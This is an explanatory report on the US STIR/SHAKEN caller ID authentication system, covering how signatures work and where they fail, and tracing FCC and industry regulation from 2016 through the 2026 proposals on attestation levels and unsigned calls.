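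Carriers pay for the system through annual fees. For 2026, the fees range from $450 for the smallest carriers to $97,500 for the largest, according to the STI-GA. More than 1,900 carriers were taking part by the end of 2025.

The STI-GA's *SPC token Revocation Policy* (2026) lists compromised credentials among the reasons a carrier can lose its permission to sign calls. A carrier also promises in a signed agreement not to give calls a higher attestation level than they qualify for, and iconectiv may revoke the permission as soon as there are signs of a breach. Most revocations in 2025 were over unpaid fees or missing paperwork.

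Carriers use the permission only to get new certificates, so a certificate they already hold can remain valid after the permission expires. For this reason, iconectiv also publishes a list of revoked certificates. Each certificate contains the list's address, and receiving carriers consult the list when they check a call.

Since American law now requires carriers to sign calls, a carrier that loses permission to sign them may be forced to break the law. The FCC (2021) noted that this let a private body, the STI-GA, put companies in breach of federal rules without oversight, so it created a right of appeal. A carrier must first use the STI-GA's appeals process. If it loses, it has 60 days to ask the FCC for a review (FindLaw).

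The system covers only carriers that an American authority has approved, and much of the world's phone traffic comes from elsewhere. In *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, Wang, Delavar and colleagues (2023) think it extremely unlikely that other countries will all trust certification authorities chosen in the United States. Their doubt is reasonable, but countries could instead run their own systems and recognise each other's signatures. Canada and France have also adopted STIR/SHAKEN. The STI-GA has drawn up a process for checking foreign governance authorities, but at the end of 2025 it was still waiting for its first application. ATIS announced in July 2026 that Numeracle would develop the vetting framework. An American gateway carrier may still have no way to check a signature from abroad.

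### What a valid signature does not prove

Wang and colleagues also make the more basic objection that STIR/SHAKEN "does not authenticate any caller ID", although the FCC describes it as caller ID authentication. It authenticates the carrier that signed the call, and everyone else has to trust that carrier about the number. They are right, because the certificates use carrier codes. Peterson and colleagues had already warned that a signature is only as reliable as the signer's security practices, and that a receiving carrier cannot tell good signers from bad ones by inspecting a call. Some carriers have since given A attestations to calls that did not qualify for them.

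Authenticating the carrier makes calls easier to trace, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they suggest that it may not solve any major problem. Without a signature, anyone who wants to find the source of a call has to question each company on the route in turn. A valid signature from the originating carrier lets them go straight to the company that dealt with the caller. The signature also makes it hard for a carrier that lies about a number to deny having made the claim.

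As an alternative, Wang and colleagues built a system that tests whether the caller holds the displayed number. It automates the precaution of hanging up on a suspicious call and ringing the number back. Their prototypes worked on landlines, mobile phones and internet phones, and needed no certificates. The system assumes that the scammer cannot intercept calls to the number's real owner. It also needs new software on people's phones or in the phone networks, so it too would take time to spread.

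Even when the attestation is accurate, a valid signature does not show that the recipient wants the call or that the call is lawful. The token has no field for consent, so an unlawful telemarketing call from a properly rented number can receive an A attestation.

The signature also does not show that the caller is honest. A scammer can rent a number, pass the carrier's identity check with a shell company's papers, and then claim to be calling from a bank. The carrier has checked the customer and the number, but it does not know what the caller will say. The name on the recipient's screen may also be wrong, since the basic STIR signature does not cover it. American terminating carriers generally look up the name in a separate database.

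A signature also does not show that a human is speaking. The clinic's carrier signs the call before anyone picks up, and none of the five fields describes the sound. If the clinic placed the same call three times, with a nurse, a recording and an AI-generated voice, the tokens would differ only in the time and perhaps the origid code. STIR has an optional field that ties a token to the keys protecting an encrypted conversation, which makes it harder for an attacker to redirect the call to someone else. That field would not show whether the voice was real either, and Wendt and Barnes do not include it in their sample SHAKEN token.

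Peterson and colleagues therefore advised against assuming that calls with valid signatures "are always good". The STI-GA writes that STIR/SHAKEN was "never meant to be a silver bullet". A signature is most useful as evidence about where a call came from. Screening software and investigators can combine it with other evidence.

### How calls lose their signatures

Even if the clinic's carrier signs the reminder call with an A-level attestation, the call loses its token when it crosses a non-IP link. The equipment that translates the INVITE can copy the two phone numbers because the older signalling has fields for them, but that signalling has no field for the token.

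Translating the call back into SIP does not restore the token. The next carrier can write a new INVITE from the information that survived, but it cannot recreate the signature without the first carrier's private key. It may sign the call itself, but ATIS advises it not to use an A or a B because it has no direct knowledge of the clinic. A call that was first signed with an A can therefore arrive with a C or with no signature.

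Calls can also lose their signatures on IP networks. Carriers often end an incoming call at the edge of their network and start a new one on the other side to apply their own routing and billing rules. Adei and colleagues report that this frequently strips the Identity header. A dishonest carrier could also remove the header on purpose, and Peterson and colleagues conceded that nothing in the header can prevent this. ATIS and the IETF have since written standards for getting tokens past non-IP links, and ATIS announced another in July 2026.

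These losses make it hard to know what to do with an unsigned call. It might come from a scammer, from a carrier that has not yet adopted the system or from a clinic whose call lost its signature on the way. A carrier that blocked every unsigned call would block many legitimate ones, but if it let them all through, scammers could avoid the system by using a carrier that does not sign. Peterson and colleagues suggested stopgaps, such as treating an unsigned call with suspicion if earlier calls from the same number had been signed. They wrote that in the long term some system of this kind would have to become mandatory for SIP calls, because carriers could not otherwise count on a signature being there.

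## 2016 to 2021: from voluntary adoption to a legal duty

For more than three years, the FCC tried to get carriers to sign calls voluntarily. In July 2016, before engineers had finished SHAKEN, FCC chairman Tom Wheeler asked major phone companies to take new action against robocalls. Thirty-three companies formed the Robocall Strike Force, chaired by AT&T chief executive Randall Stephenson, and had 60 days to produce a plan.

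### The Robocall Strike Force

The group sped up the work on SHAKEN, so the ballot on the draft took place in October 2016 instead of December. It also tried blocking calls that displayed numbers used only to receive calls, since any such call must be spoofed. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had numbers of this kind, and scammers displayed them when demanding payment of invented tax debts. With the government's permission, carriers began a trial in which they blocked calls that appeared to come from those numbers.

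Complaints about IRS scam calls fell from a high of 43,000 in late August to 3,700 in mid-October, according to the Robocall Strike Force (2016). One member saw daily calls with numbers linked to the scam fall from 8,000 to 1,000. The steepest drop in complaints coincided with the blocking trial, so blocking probably caused much, though perhaps not all, of the fall.

Blocking stopped scam calls only on the networks of carriers that used it. One carrier that was already blocking a number used in IRS scams stopped 1.4 million calls from that number between July and September 2016. The Strike Force explained that the scammers kept using the number because other carriers let the calls through. It also expected them to switch to random numbers in ordinary use, which carriers could not safely block.

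The companies did not agree on a timetable for signing calls. The FCC's *Robocall Strike Force Update* (2016) listed deadlines for full deployment among the work still to do. Wheeler told the group, "We need solutions now," at a meeting covered in Fortune's *The FCC Chairman Isn't Happy With the Tech Industry's 'Robocall Strike Force'* (2016). Six months later, the Industry Robocall Strike Force (2017) reported that ATIS had opened a free system for testing the new standard, and that about ten companies had signed up to use it or were about to. The industry had still not decided who would run the certificate system.

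### Permission to block calls

The FCC meanwhile loosened the duty to complete calls, which had made carriers wary of blocking anything. In November 2017 it let them block calls from four kinds of number, which the FCC (2017) set out in its announcement:

- numbers whose owners had asked carriers to block them, such as the IRS numbers in the trial
- impossible numbers, such as those with an area code that does not exist
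- numbers that nobody had assigned to a carrier
- numbers that a carrier held but had not put into use

Carriers did not need their customers' consent to block such calls, because the FCC presumed that nobody wanted them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Targets "Robocalls" By Enabling Voice Providers to Block Inherently Suspect Phone Numbers* (2017) pointed out that blocking was optional. A carrier that blocked other kinds of call could still be liable under the call completion rules, according to a passage of the order quoted in Manatt's *FCC Permits Some Robocall Blocking*. A scammer could get round all four categories by displaying a number that was in use, as the Strike Force had predicted.

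In June 2019 the FCC ruled that carriers could block unwanted calls by default, using any reasonable method of analysing call patterns, if they told their customers and let them opt out. The default mattered because few people had chosen to use blocking tools. In 2016 the Strike Force had reported that a plurality of experts put the share of consumers using them below 10%. The FCC also proposed to protect carriers from liability for blocking calls that failed a signature check, which would have given them a practical reason to check signatures. But it still did not require carriers to block calls or check signatures.

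### The 2018 letters and the position at the end of 2019

Wheeler's successor, Ajit Pai, also used encouragement and threats to promote call signing. An FCC advisory group had recommended in May 2018 that companies capable of signing calls start within about a year. On November 5, 2018, Pai wrote to 14 major carriers, asking them to have a system running by the end of 2019. He told the seven that seemed to have no concrete plans to make some without delay. He warned in the FCC's *Chairman Pai Calls on Industry to Adopt Anti-Spoofing Protocols to Help Consumers* (2018) that if the industry fell behind, "we will take action".

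The FCC did not order carriers to sign calls at first. It argued that writing a rule would probably take more than a year and that the rule could then be delayed in court (FCC, 2019). It also believed that the law would oblige it to leave open which technical standard carriers had to use. The FCC issued its order 16 months after Pai's letters, so the voluntary route may not have saved any time. But the industry used those months to choose iconectiv and set up the certificate system, which a mandate would have needed anyway.

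The replies to Pai's letters were mixed. Some carriers committed themselves to signing in 2019, while others hedged, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Pai* (2019). AT&T was still looking for partners with which to exchange signed calls, as TransNexus' *Providers respond to call to implement STIR/SHAKEN* summarised its letter. By the end of 2019 half of the 14 had begun to exchange signed calls with other companies. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Implementation of TRACED Act* (2020) compiled this picture from the carriers' own reports:

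| Position at the end of 2019 | Carriers |
|---|---|
| Had upgraded their networks and exchanged some signed calls with other carriers | AT&T, Bandwidth, Charter, Comcast, Cox, T-Mobile, Verizon |
| Had upgraded their networks but were still negotiating or testing the exchange of signed calls | Frontier, Sprint, U.S. Cellular, Vonage |
| Had made limited progress on upgrades | CenturyLink, Google, TDS |

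Even the leading carriers were authenticating far more calls within their own networks than between networks. Comcast authenticated virtually all calls between its residential customers, but only about 14% of the calls they received from other companies arrived with a signature that Comcast could verify. Cox reported a similar figure. Verizon was signing under half of its outbound traffic to one partner and less than 5% to each of three others.

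### Why voluntary adoption stalled

A carrier that signs calls pays for the equipment, software and certificates, but the benefit goes mainly to people who use other carriers. When a clinic's carrier signs a reminder call, the patient benefits only if every carrier in between preserves the signature and the patient's carrier checks it. If half of all calls start with a carrier that signs, and half end with a carrier that verifies, only a quarter get both, assuming the two are independent. The share is lower still once some calls lose their signatures on non-IP links. The first carriers to adopt the system therefore pay the full cost while it provides only a small part of its eventual benefit.

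Partial adoption also makes a missing signature almost useless as a warning. If scammers never sign and 20% of legitimate calls arrive signed, a scam call is only 1.25 times as likely as a legitimate one to arrive unsigned (100% against 80%). Once 95% of legitimate calls arrive signed, it is 20 times as likely. A carrier that screens calls gains most from the system when nearly every other carrier has joined, so each has a reason to wait for the others to join first.

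Verizon told the FCC that adopting call authentication was "a classic collectivity challenge" which the industry might not overcome on its own. Sprint said that call authentication would not be useful without universal adoption, as Sophos' *Phone carriers must authenticate calls to fight robocalls says FCC* (2020) reported. Consistent with this, the carriers started with calls that began and ended on their own networks, where one company bore the cost and its own customers benefited. Those calls also needed a signature least, because the carrier already knew both parties.

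Carriers also faced practical obstacles. Iconectiv did not approve the first certification authorities until December 2019, the month of Pai's deadline. Before then, Bandwidth had been exchanging calls with Verizon using certificates that Bandwidth had signed itself. TDS, which serves many rural areas, expected to exchange only a small share of its calls in a form that could carry a signature, because many of its links to other carriers did not use IP. More time and better equipment would have helped such companies, but would not have persuaded carriers that made their money from robocall traffic, which had no reason to adopt authentication voluntarily.

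### The TRACED Act

Congress made call signing compulsory on December 30, 2019, with the Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act, or TRACED Act. The Act gave the FCC 18 months to make carriers adopt STIR/SHAKEN on their IP networks. It also settled which standard to use, a question the FCC had expected to have to leave open.

On non-IP networks, where STIR/SHAKEN does not work, carriers had to take "reasonable measures" to adopt effective caller ID authentication. The Act let the FCC delay either duty for carriers facing undue hardship, and required it to reconsider those delays every year. It also required a delay for networks that depended on non-IP technology for which no authentication method was yet available. Carriers already well advanced in adopting authentication could apply for an exemption.

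Congress barred carriers from adding a separate charge for call authentication to the bills of consumers and small businesses, though they could still recover the cost through their general prices. The Act also required the FCC to register a single industry consortium to trace suspect calls to their source, and to review every three years whether the authentication technology was working.

### The March 2020 order and its arithmetic

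On March 31, 2020, the FCC ordered carriers to adopt STIR/SHAKEN on their IP networks by June 30, 2021. An originating carrier had to sign its customers' calls and, where technically feasible, pass the signature to the next carrier. A terminating carrier had to verify the signatures it received. Carriers also had to authenticate calls that stayed on their own networks, though they could do so without the full certificate system. The order did not apply to companies that did not control the equipment needed to sign calls, such as many resellers.

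Some carriers had asked for a narrower or later rule. ACA Connects, which represents smaller cable companies, wanted the FCC to bind only carriers that originated large volumes of illegal robocalls. The FCC replied that robocallers would move to other carriers. The IRS trial supports that answer because scammers blocked by one network had continued to reach people through others.

Another objection concerned businesses that rent a number from one carrier and place calls through a second, which may be unable to give those calls an A-level attestation. Some commenters wanted the FCC to wait until engineers had solved this problem. The FCC refused, partly because an open-ended delay would have rewarded companies for prolonging the work on standards. State attorneys general had urged the FCC to impose a mandate promptly if carriers missed the 2019 target. Others suggested a deadline of June 1,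 2020, but the FCC thought this would make the Act's exemptions meaningless, because it had until December 30, 2020 to decide on them.

The FCC estimated the cost of illegal robocalls in two parts. For nuisance and wasted time, it assumed that Americans received 30 billion illegal scam robocalls a year and would gain ten cents from avoiding each one, for a total of $3 billion. For fraud, it used a survey by Truecaller, which makes a caller ID app. In it, 17% of adults said they had lost money to a phone scam in the past year, an average of $244 each. Applied to 253 million adults, those figures give about 43 million victims and $10.5 billion in losses.

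Participants at an FCC meeting in July 2019 estimated that running STIR/SHAKEN would cost each carrier between $15,000 and $300,000 a year. For about 2,600 carriers, that comes to between $39 million and $780 million a year. The largest carriers would also have to spend tens of millions of dollars each to set the system up.

The benefit figures count all the harm done by illegal robocalls, including calls from genuine numbers, which a signature would not stop. The FCC acknowledged that STIR/SHAKEN was "necessary but not, alone, a solution", and it did not estimate what share of the harm signing would prevent. Still, even at the highest running cost, the system would pay for itself each year by preventing about 6% of the $13.5 billion in harm. If people had lost only a tenth of what Truecaller's survey implied, it would have to prevent about 19% of the smaller total. Setup costs would temporarily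 raise both percentages.

Individual carriers differed widely from the average. Smithville Telephone Company calculated that a benefit of $3 billion a year came to only 55 cents a month for each phone line in the country, and doubted that this was enough to justify the rule. A small rural carrier with 319 customers told the FCC that signing calls might cost it $100,000 a year, or about $26 per customer per month. The expense would be hard to justify to those customers, because they would benefit from the system whether or not their own carrier signed calls.

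### Extensions and exemptions

The FCC dealt with such cases in a second order, adopted on September 29, 2020. It gave carriers with 100,000 or fewer subscriber lines two more years, until June 30, 2023, though it later shortened the extension for some of them. It gave one more year to services that a carrier had already applied to discontinue, and an extension with no fixed end to non-IP parts of networks. The FCC also excused carriers for as long as they could not get a certificate. The Governance Authority's rules at the time required a carrier to have direct access to phone numbers from the national administrators, but many internet-phone companies got their numbers from other carriers.

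The small-carrier extension helped companies like the one with 319 customers, but a company with few subscriber lines can still place a great many calls, since one robocaller with an internet connection may dial millions of numbers. A carrier's line count was a better measure of its ability to pay than of the risk it posed. The FCC therefore required carriers with extensions to run a robocall mitigation programme until they signed their calls. They had to take reasonable steps to avoid originating illegal robocalls and help trace any that got through.

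For non-IP networks, the FCC concluded that no effective authentication method existed yet. It would accept one only once standards bodies had finished it and carriers could buy the equipment. In the meantime, a carrier could either convert its network to IP or help develop a solution, so carriers that helped could keep their old equipment for years. Under the main proposal, the signed token would travel separately over the internet while the call used the old network, but companies disagreed widely about whether this was practical.

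The same order banned the separate charges, as Congress had required. It also applied the signing rules to intermediate carriers for the first time, because they could otherwise discard a call's signature in transit.

### What large carriers did before the deadline

The number of carriers approved to sign calls rose from 34 when the FCC wrote its September order to 72 in December 2020. Seven large carriers won exemptions that month: AT&T (for its landline network), Bandwidth, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Verizon Wireless and Vonage. The exemptions changed little in practice, because each carrier had to show that it expected to be able to authenticate all SIP calls it exchanged with suitably equipped partners by June 30, 2021, the deadline for everyone else, and later had to confirm that it had succeeded.

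Signed calls between companies became more common, but unevenly. In filings collected in the FCC's *Report to Congress on Caller ID Authentication Implementation Progress* (2020), Cox said that about 32% of incoming calls to its residential customers were signed, more than double the share a year earlier. At Comcast, the signed share of calls from other companies had risen only from about 14% to 18% by September 2020. CenturyLink, by then called Lumen, had moved from preparing its network to signing all IP calls that originated on it.

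Several of the same companies, despite their large engineering staffs, asked for more than the 18 months Congress had allowed to convert particular parts of their networks. AT&T wanted another year to upgrade older IP equipment and move traffic onto routes that could carry signatures. Verizon wanted three years for one part of its fibre network, and Lumen wanted six months in case equipment arrived late. UScellular still had to arrange connections with other carriers.

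Most of the early progress was on calls from households and mobile phones. AT&T was still working on its internet-phone service for businesses, Cox was a few months from signing business calls, and Verizon had begun signing for only some large customers. The Strike Force had estimated in 2016 that more than 90% of robocalls entered the phone network through wholesale internet-phone gateways, so carriers had begun with the calls least likely to be robocalls. This was still useful, because unsigned calls become more suspicious as more of the ordinary calls are signed. But it left a large part of the problem with small and wholesale carriers, many of which had two more years before they had to sign any calls.

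### The Robocall Mitigation Database

In its September 2020 order, the FCC created the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register in which carriers had to file certifications by June 30, 2021. It did so because a deadline alone would have done little if the FCC had to find and fine each carrier that missed it, and its fines against robocallers had often gone unpaid. Each carrier had to certify whether it had adopted STIR/SHAKEN throughout its network, in part of it, or not at all. Carriers in the last two groups also had to describe their robocall mitigation programmes (see Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Requires All Voice Providers to Implement STIR/SHAKEN or Adopt Robocall Mitigation Plans by Mid-2021*, 2020).

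From September 28, 2021, 90 days after the filing deadline, intermediate and terminating carriers had to refuse all calls sent to them directly by a carrier that was not in the database. If the clinic's carrier failed to register, the next carrier on the route could no longer accept the reminder call, even if it was lawful. The clinic would have to find another carrier, and the unregistered one would soon have little service to offer. The requirement was a change from 2007, when FCC staff had told carriers that they could not block calls.

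The refusal rule also changed the incentives that had held back voluntary adoption. Signing calls mostly benefited other companies' customers, but a carrier that failed to register would now lose its own business. The FCC didn't have to collect a fine for this to happen, because the carriers next to it on the route had to refuse its calls or break the rules themselves. The FCC extended the same principle to foreign carriers that sent calls displaying American numbers directly to American companies, but it put off enforcing that part.

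Registration was much easier than signing, however. A carrier joined the database by filing its own certification, and the FCC did not check the claims before listing it, though it could later remove a carrier whose filing proved deficient. Carriers also had to refuse calls only if the immediate upstream carrier was unlisted, and did not have to establish who had handled the call before that. An unregistered company could therefore still get calls through if one registered carrier broke the rule and passed them on.

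## 2021 to 2026: extending the signing duty to the rest of the call path

The signing deadline of June 30, 2021 mainly bound large carriers. Small carriers had up to two more years, gateway carriers did not have to sign the calls they brought in from abroad, and an intermediate carrier that received an unsigned call could pass it on unsigned. A robocaller could keep its calls unsigned by choosing a carrier in one of these groups. The FCC dealt with the gaps one at a time, and each rule applied only to IP networks:

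| Carriers | What they had to do | Deadline | Year of the FCC's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small carriers that sell no connections of their own | Sign their customers' calls | June 30, 2022 | 2021 |
| Most other small carriers | Sign their customers' calls | June 30, 2023 | 2020 |
| Gateway carriers | Sign unsigned calls from abroad that display American numbers | June 30, 2023 | 2022 |
| The first intermediate carrier on a route | Sign unsigned calls that come directly from the originating carrier | December 31, 2023 | 2023 |
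| Every carrier with a duty to sign | Choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate | September 18, 2025 | 2024 |

### Small, gateway and intermediate carriers

The small-carrier extension covered both rural phone companies, which may own the lines to their customers' homes, and small internet-phone companies, whose customers may buy broadband from someone else. In 2021 the FCC concluded that small carriers of the internet-phone kind were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls, so it ended their extension a year early. It also thought the burden had eased, because more companies had begun to sell signing systems. To tell the two kinds apart, the FCC asked whether the carrier or an affiliate sold any of the connections its customers used. Any carrier could answer that easily, but the FCC did not consider how each carrier behaved, so honest internet-phone companies also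 lost the extra year.

Some companies still did not have to sign. Small satellite carriers kept an extension because they had very few customers with American numbers and satellite calls cost too much for mass robocalling. Resellers that own no switches or similar equipment also remained exempt, and their wholesale carriers must sign for them.

In May 2022, the FCC extended the signing duty to gateway carriers, which must sign any unsigned call from abroad that displays an American number if they pass it on over an IP link. These calls normally get a C-level attestation, which the FCC considered better than no signature.

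The gateway rule works only if carriers can tell which of their suppliers are foreign. The FCC came to believe that some foreign carriers had set up token facilities in the United States to avoid scrutiny. In May 2026 it proposed treating any carrier incorporated abroad as foreign, wherever its equipment was. This definition would still miss American shell companies run from overseas.

An originating carrier in the United States might send calls unsigned because it was exempt or because it ignored the rules. In 2020 the FCC had told intermediate carriers either to sign such calls or to cooperate with efforts to trace them. A separate order soon required every carrier to cooperate with tracing, so an intermediate carrier could decline to sign without taking on any extra duty. In March 2023 the FCC therefore required the first intermediate carrier on a route to sign any unsigned IP call it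 received directly from the originating carrier.

If the clinic's carrier failed to sign a reminder call, the next carrier now had to sign it, normally with a C-level attestation. The FCC did not require this of carriers further along the route because of the burden and because it expected progress on non-IP networks, so if a later non-IP link removed the attestation, no carrier had to replace it.

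The number of carriers approved to sign calls rose from 72 in December 2020 to roughly 1,400 by the end of 2023, judging by the additions and removals the STI-GA reported for later years. Most of these carriers joined during the period when the deadlines fell, which suggests the rules had an effect. The count cannot show which rule had the most effect, partly because the final deadline for small carriers was the same day as the one for gateway carriers.

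### Signing with another carrier's certificate

Many carriers met their duty to sign calls by having someone else do it. Some hired a company to run the signing software. Others relied on a carrier further along the route to choose the attestation level and sign with its own certificate. These arrangements saved small carriers money, but they could make a signature misleading, as critics told the FCC.

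If the clinic's carrier relied on a wholesale carrier in this way, the wholesale carrier would sign the reminder call without having dealt with the clinic, so it would have no sound basis for an A attestation. The signature would also name the wholesale carrier, so anyone investigating the call would start with the wrong company. A carrier that served robocallers could use the same arrangement to send millions of calls without its name appearing on any of them.

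In 2021, TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, saw no harm in another company signing calls with the originating carrier's certificate, but thought that signing with the other company's certificate undermined the system. The FCC made the same distinction in November 2024. A carrier may pay another company to sign its calls, but the carrier must make every decision about attestation levels itself, and the signature must use the carrier's own certificate. The order took effect on September 18, 2025, according to the law firm TLP's *FCC Publishes 3rd Party Caller ID Authentication Rules in Fed. Reg* (2025).

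Carriers responded by obtaining approval from iconectiv, which they need before they can use their own certificates. According to the STI-GA, just over 100 new carriers obtained approval in 2024. More than 550 did in 2025, most of them between June and the end of September.

This is the clearest case of a rule changing what carriers did. The rise was about fivefold and came mostly in the months just before the deadline. The STI-GA had expected that 2025 might bring a contraction, because the FCC had just begun removing more than 2,000 non-compliant filings from its register. A federal government shutdown that started on October 1 helps explain why approvals slowed afterwards, since iconectiv could not check the FCC's databases, but it cannot explain the earlier surge.

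The order made more carriers answerable for their calls. The STI-GA reported that calls became quicker to trace because signatures now identified the originating carrier directly. But the order did not ensure that the new signers chose accurate attestation levels. Even after the surge, the number of approved carriers was less than a fifth of the number in the FCC's register. Many of the rest had no duty to sign, because they were resellers, foreign carriers or companies with only non-IP networks.

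Some of the new applicants were foreign. The STI-GA decided that a signer's location should not matter as long as it signed only calls from American numbers. In May 2026, however, the FCC asked whether it should do more to keep foreign carriers from getting permission to sign.

### Non-IP networks

Having more carriers sign calls does not help when a call loses its signature on the way. TransNexus found that only 42.8% of calls arrived signed over six months ending around January 2025. The FCC used this figure to suggest that as many as 57.2% of calls that start out signed may arrive unsigned. That estimate is probably too high, because the calls that arrived unsigned include those that were never signed.

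Replacing non-IP equipment with IP equipment is the most complete remedy. STIR/SHAKEN then works without additions, and the carrier can use the new network for other services. The FCC prefers this solution, but it is slow because two carriers can exchange a signed call directly only if both have IP equipment where their networks meet.

In-band authentication sends a compact form of the caller ID information through the old network, inside the signalling that sets up the call. When the call returns to an IP network, the next carrier uses that information to create a token. This works only if the old equipment can carry the extra data, so carriers may have to upgrade or reconfigure switches that they hope to scrap.

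Out-of-band authentication sends the token around the old network, so the old switches don't have to handle it. If the clinic's call is about to enter a non-IP link, its carrier uploads the token to a server on the internet. A carrier on the far side uses the two phone numbers to find the token and reattaches it to the call. However, carriers on both sides must use compatible servers, retrieve the token before the phone rings, and protect the token, which is in effect a signed record of who called whom.

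In April 2025 the FCC began a proceeding to decide whether these methods are now effective and available enough to end the delay that the TRACED Act gives non-IP networks. It also asked whether to require carriers that still have such networks to adopt at least one of the methods by a fixed date.

The main difficulty is cost. A small rural carrier that plans to replace its switches in a few years would have to pay for a temporary fix and then for the new network, and spending money on the fix could delay the replacement. But a carrier that keeps its old links also harms other companies, whose signatures are lost there, and without a deadline it has little reason to take that harm into account. A published standard shows that engineers have agreed on a method, but it doesn't establish that a carrier with 319 customers can afford to use it. ATIS, whose members wrote the standards for non-IP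 authentication, also objected in October 2025, telling the FCC that "standards are not a proxy for regulations" and that a mandate would need its own legal and factual analysis.

In May 2026 the FCC still described its non-IP proposal as pending. Meanwhile, it had promoted the move to IP by opening a separate proceeding in 2025 on IP links between carriers and adopting rules in March 2026 that make it easier for phone companies to retire copper lines.

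### Why carriers give A-level attestations they cannot support

A signature that reaches the receiving carrier intact can still mislead if the signing carrier chose the wrong attestation level. By 2025 the STI-GA, the FCC and many carriers agreed that this happened often, and that the carriers signing the most robocalls were giving most of their calls A-level attestation.

Part of the problem is that the SHAKEN standard gives carriers discretion in judging a customer's right to a number, and the FCC believes some carriers have interpreted that discretion too generously. Lingo Telecom, for example, gave A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed calls that carried an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. It had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer had the right to use the displayed numbers.

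Even a careful carrier may lack the facts it needs to give a call an A if the customer rented its number elsewhere or bought its service through a reseller. Such customers still have reason to want an A, because attestation levels affect which calls screening software blocks or labels as spam. They may leave a carrier that insists on proof for one that does not.

Some carriers choose the wrong attestation level on purpose. ZipDX, a conferencing company whose chief executive has long campaigned against robocalls, gave the FCC evidence that carriers overstate the level to make calls look trustworthy and understate it so that calls attract less scrutiny. Other carriers seem to misunderstand their role. A wholesale carrier may give a reseller's calls a C because it thinks it is an intermediate carrier, although under the FCC's rules it is the originating carrier.

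Poor checking appears to be common even when carriers have the information they need, according to figures from Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for carriers. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs. Nobody can have a right to use an invalid number, so even a basic check would have ruled out an A, and these carriers either did not check or ignored the result.

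Carriers have also faced little risk of permanently losing permission to sign calls because of improper attestations. The STI-GA told the FCC that it had never, on its own initiative, permanently revoked a carrier's permission except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It said it had contacted some carriers about improper attestations, and they had corrected the problem or later regained their permission.

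The FCC has not settled which cause matters most. In its May 2026 proposals, it calls a lack of specific rules the "primary cause" of improper attestations, then in the next paragraph calls dishonest carriers the "main driver". Clearer definitions would help carriers that misunderstand the standard, but carriers that profit from robocalls will change only if someone catches them.

### Verified caller names

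In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring terminating carriers to show a verified caller name whenever they show that a call has an A-level attestation. Some phones already mark these calls with a tick or similar symbol. The mark means the number is probably genuine, but most people want to know who is calling.

Under the FCC's proposal, originating carriers would have to check that the caller's name is accurate and send it securely. They might have to use Rich Call Data, an extension of STIR/SHAKEN that puts details such as the caller's name in a signed token. A patient called by a clinic would then see a name that the clinic's carrier had checked and signed. The duty to verify names would also cover companies that sell "call branding", the display of a business's name on the phones it calls, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall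 Protections* (2025).

The proposal would leave some calls without a verified name. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice* points out that it would apply only where the terminating carrier chooses to show that a call received an A, so a carrier could avoid the work by removing the mark from its customers' screens. Rich Call Data also needs an IP network from end to end, so a non-IP link would remove the name along with the signature.

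Critics disputed the assumption that an A makes a call trustworthy. The National Consumer Law Center and two other groups argued in January 2026 that even calls with an A are not always safe, because callers can rent numbers temporarily (summarised in NCLC 2026). Transaction Network Services wanted the FCC to fix A-level attestations before making anything else depend on them. A scammer with an undeserved A and a false business name would look more convincing than one who displays only a number. The FCC later accepted that improper attestations could undermine the names, and its next set of proposals dealt with the attestations.

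### What the May 2026 proposal would change

The FCC proposed in May 2026 to write the SHAKEN standard's A, B and C levels into its own rules, along with what a carrier must do to justify each one. The proposal would also make carriers vet their upstream carriers more thoroughly. In *FCC Proposes Significant Expansion of Know-Your-Upstream Provider and STIR/SHAKEN Requirements* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the proposed oversight of call signing a "significant shift" for the FCC.

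A carrier would have to meet the FCC's requirements for knowing its customer before it could give an A or a B. For an A, it would also have to verify the customer's right to the number in an approved way. It could do this if it had assigned the number itself, or by accepting a delegate certificate that a reseller had obtained from the company that assigned the number. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which Lingo relied on, would no longer be enough. A carrier also could not give an A to a number that should never place calls, such as an unassigned one.

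The FCC left open how to treat a business that rents its number from one carrier and calls through another. It asked whether businesses should be able to use delegate certificates too, and whether a contract that lists specific numbers should count as proof. If it allows neither, such a business's calls would get a B at best. Stricter criteria would make an A more reliable, but some lawful callers would no longer get one.

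The proposal would also prohibit carriers from deliberately giving calls attestations that are too high or too low. Carriers could not sell better attestations, or threaten to lower a customer's attestations unless the customer bought another product. The FCC said it was concerned about such deals but asked for evidence on whether they are widespread.

The company that deals directly with the caller, even if it is a reseller, would choose the attestation level, and the originating carrier would have to apply it. This puts the decision with whoever knows most about the caller, but an originating carrier might have to sign a call with an A attestation on a reseller's word, with no knowledge of its own. The FCC acknowledged that this arrangement may conflict with the SHAKEN standard, which treats an attestation as the originating carrier's own statement, and asked whether the originating carrier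 should keep the final say.

#### The remaining extensions

The FCC proposed to end the extension for carriers that cannot obtain permission to sign. Its staff found 338 filings that claimed this extension, about 3.2% of the register, and judged that none properly explained why it applied. In 272, the carrier said it did not control the necessary equipment, which is the ground for a separate exemption. Another 57 gave inadequate reasons, such as relying on another carrier to sign. The rest came from relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities, which the FCC is considering separately.

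The FCC only asked whether to end the extension for small satellite carriers. Its draft had apparently gone further, because a week before the vote the Satellite Industry Association asked it to remove or revise a proposal to repeal the extension. Only nine carriers have claimed the extension. The FCC now thinks that its original reasons for granting it, few customers and expensive calls, showed that these carriers posed little risk but not that signing would be a hardship for them. The delay for non-IP networks would remain because Congress wrote it into the TRACED Act.

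#### Refusing unsigned calls

The most far-reaching part of the proposal would require intermediate and terminating carriers to block any unsigned IP call that displays an American number, except 911 and other public safety calls. The FCC reasons that once every carrier with an IP network must sign, an unsigned IP call indicates that somebody has broken the rules. In about 35% of the traces that ZipDX examined, the originating carrier had apparently not signed the call.

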